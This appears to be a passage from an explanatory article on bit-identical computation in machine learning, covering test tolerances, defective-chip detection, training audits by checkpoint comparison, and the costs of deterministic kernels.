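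Supporters reply that bit-identical results make other faults much easier to find. When small differences are normal, engineers have to choose a tolerance for their tests, and a real bug can go undetected if its effect falls within that tolerance. Thinking Machines Lab criticizes loosening the tolerance when a test fails. If results should match exactly, any mismatch points to a changed input, a software change or a defective chip. Ma and colleagues relied on exact matching to recognize the errors of defective machines, which they paired with healthy ones.

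Bit-identity also makes some audits possible. In Arun and colleagues' scheme, a customer pays two companies to train the same model. If the results differ, a referee compares short digital fingerprints of their saved work to find the first training step, and then the first operation, where they diverged. The referee recomputes only that operation to see which company got it wrong. If each company saves 20 checkpoints per round, it has to repeat less than 6% of the training. The scheme fails if honest companies can get different bits. The alternative, a cryptographic proof that a company ran the program correctly, takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as running the program.

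An auditor who needs to check only a few answers may not need special kernels. If the operator records the chip, software and batch size, the auditor can imitate that chip's rounding on another computer, as both Cankaya and Badash et al. did. Cooper et al. put the slowdown from Badash et al.'s method at about tenfold, but it affects only the answers being checked.

A bit-identical copy of the trained model removes the need to justify a tolerance during certification. The trained model's test results, including those for close decisions, also apply to the copy, but the copy makes the same mistakes. Batch-invariant kernels offer a similar benefit to developers who test on production equipment. They would reduce the 36 combinations above to six, because batch size would no longer affect the results.

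Bit-identical results are easier to justify for a small controller with one chip and a fixed program than for a large chatbot service. In the controller, they may add little overhead, and they make every test easier to interpret. In public chatbot services, the faults that investigators traced were mostly bugs and wrong settings, which identical arithmetic would not have prevented. A company willing to accept the 60% slowdown in Thinking Machines Lab's server test could instead use that computing time to check each answer independently, which could also catch errors common to all the machines.
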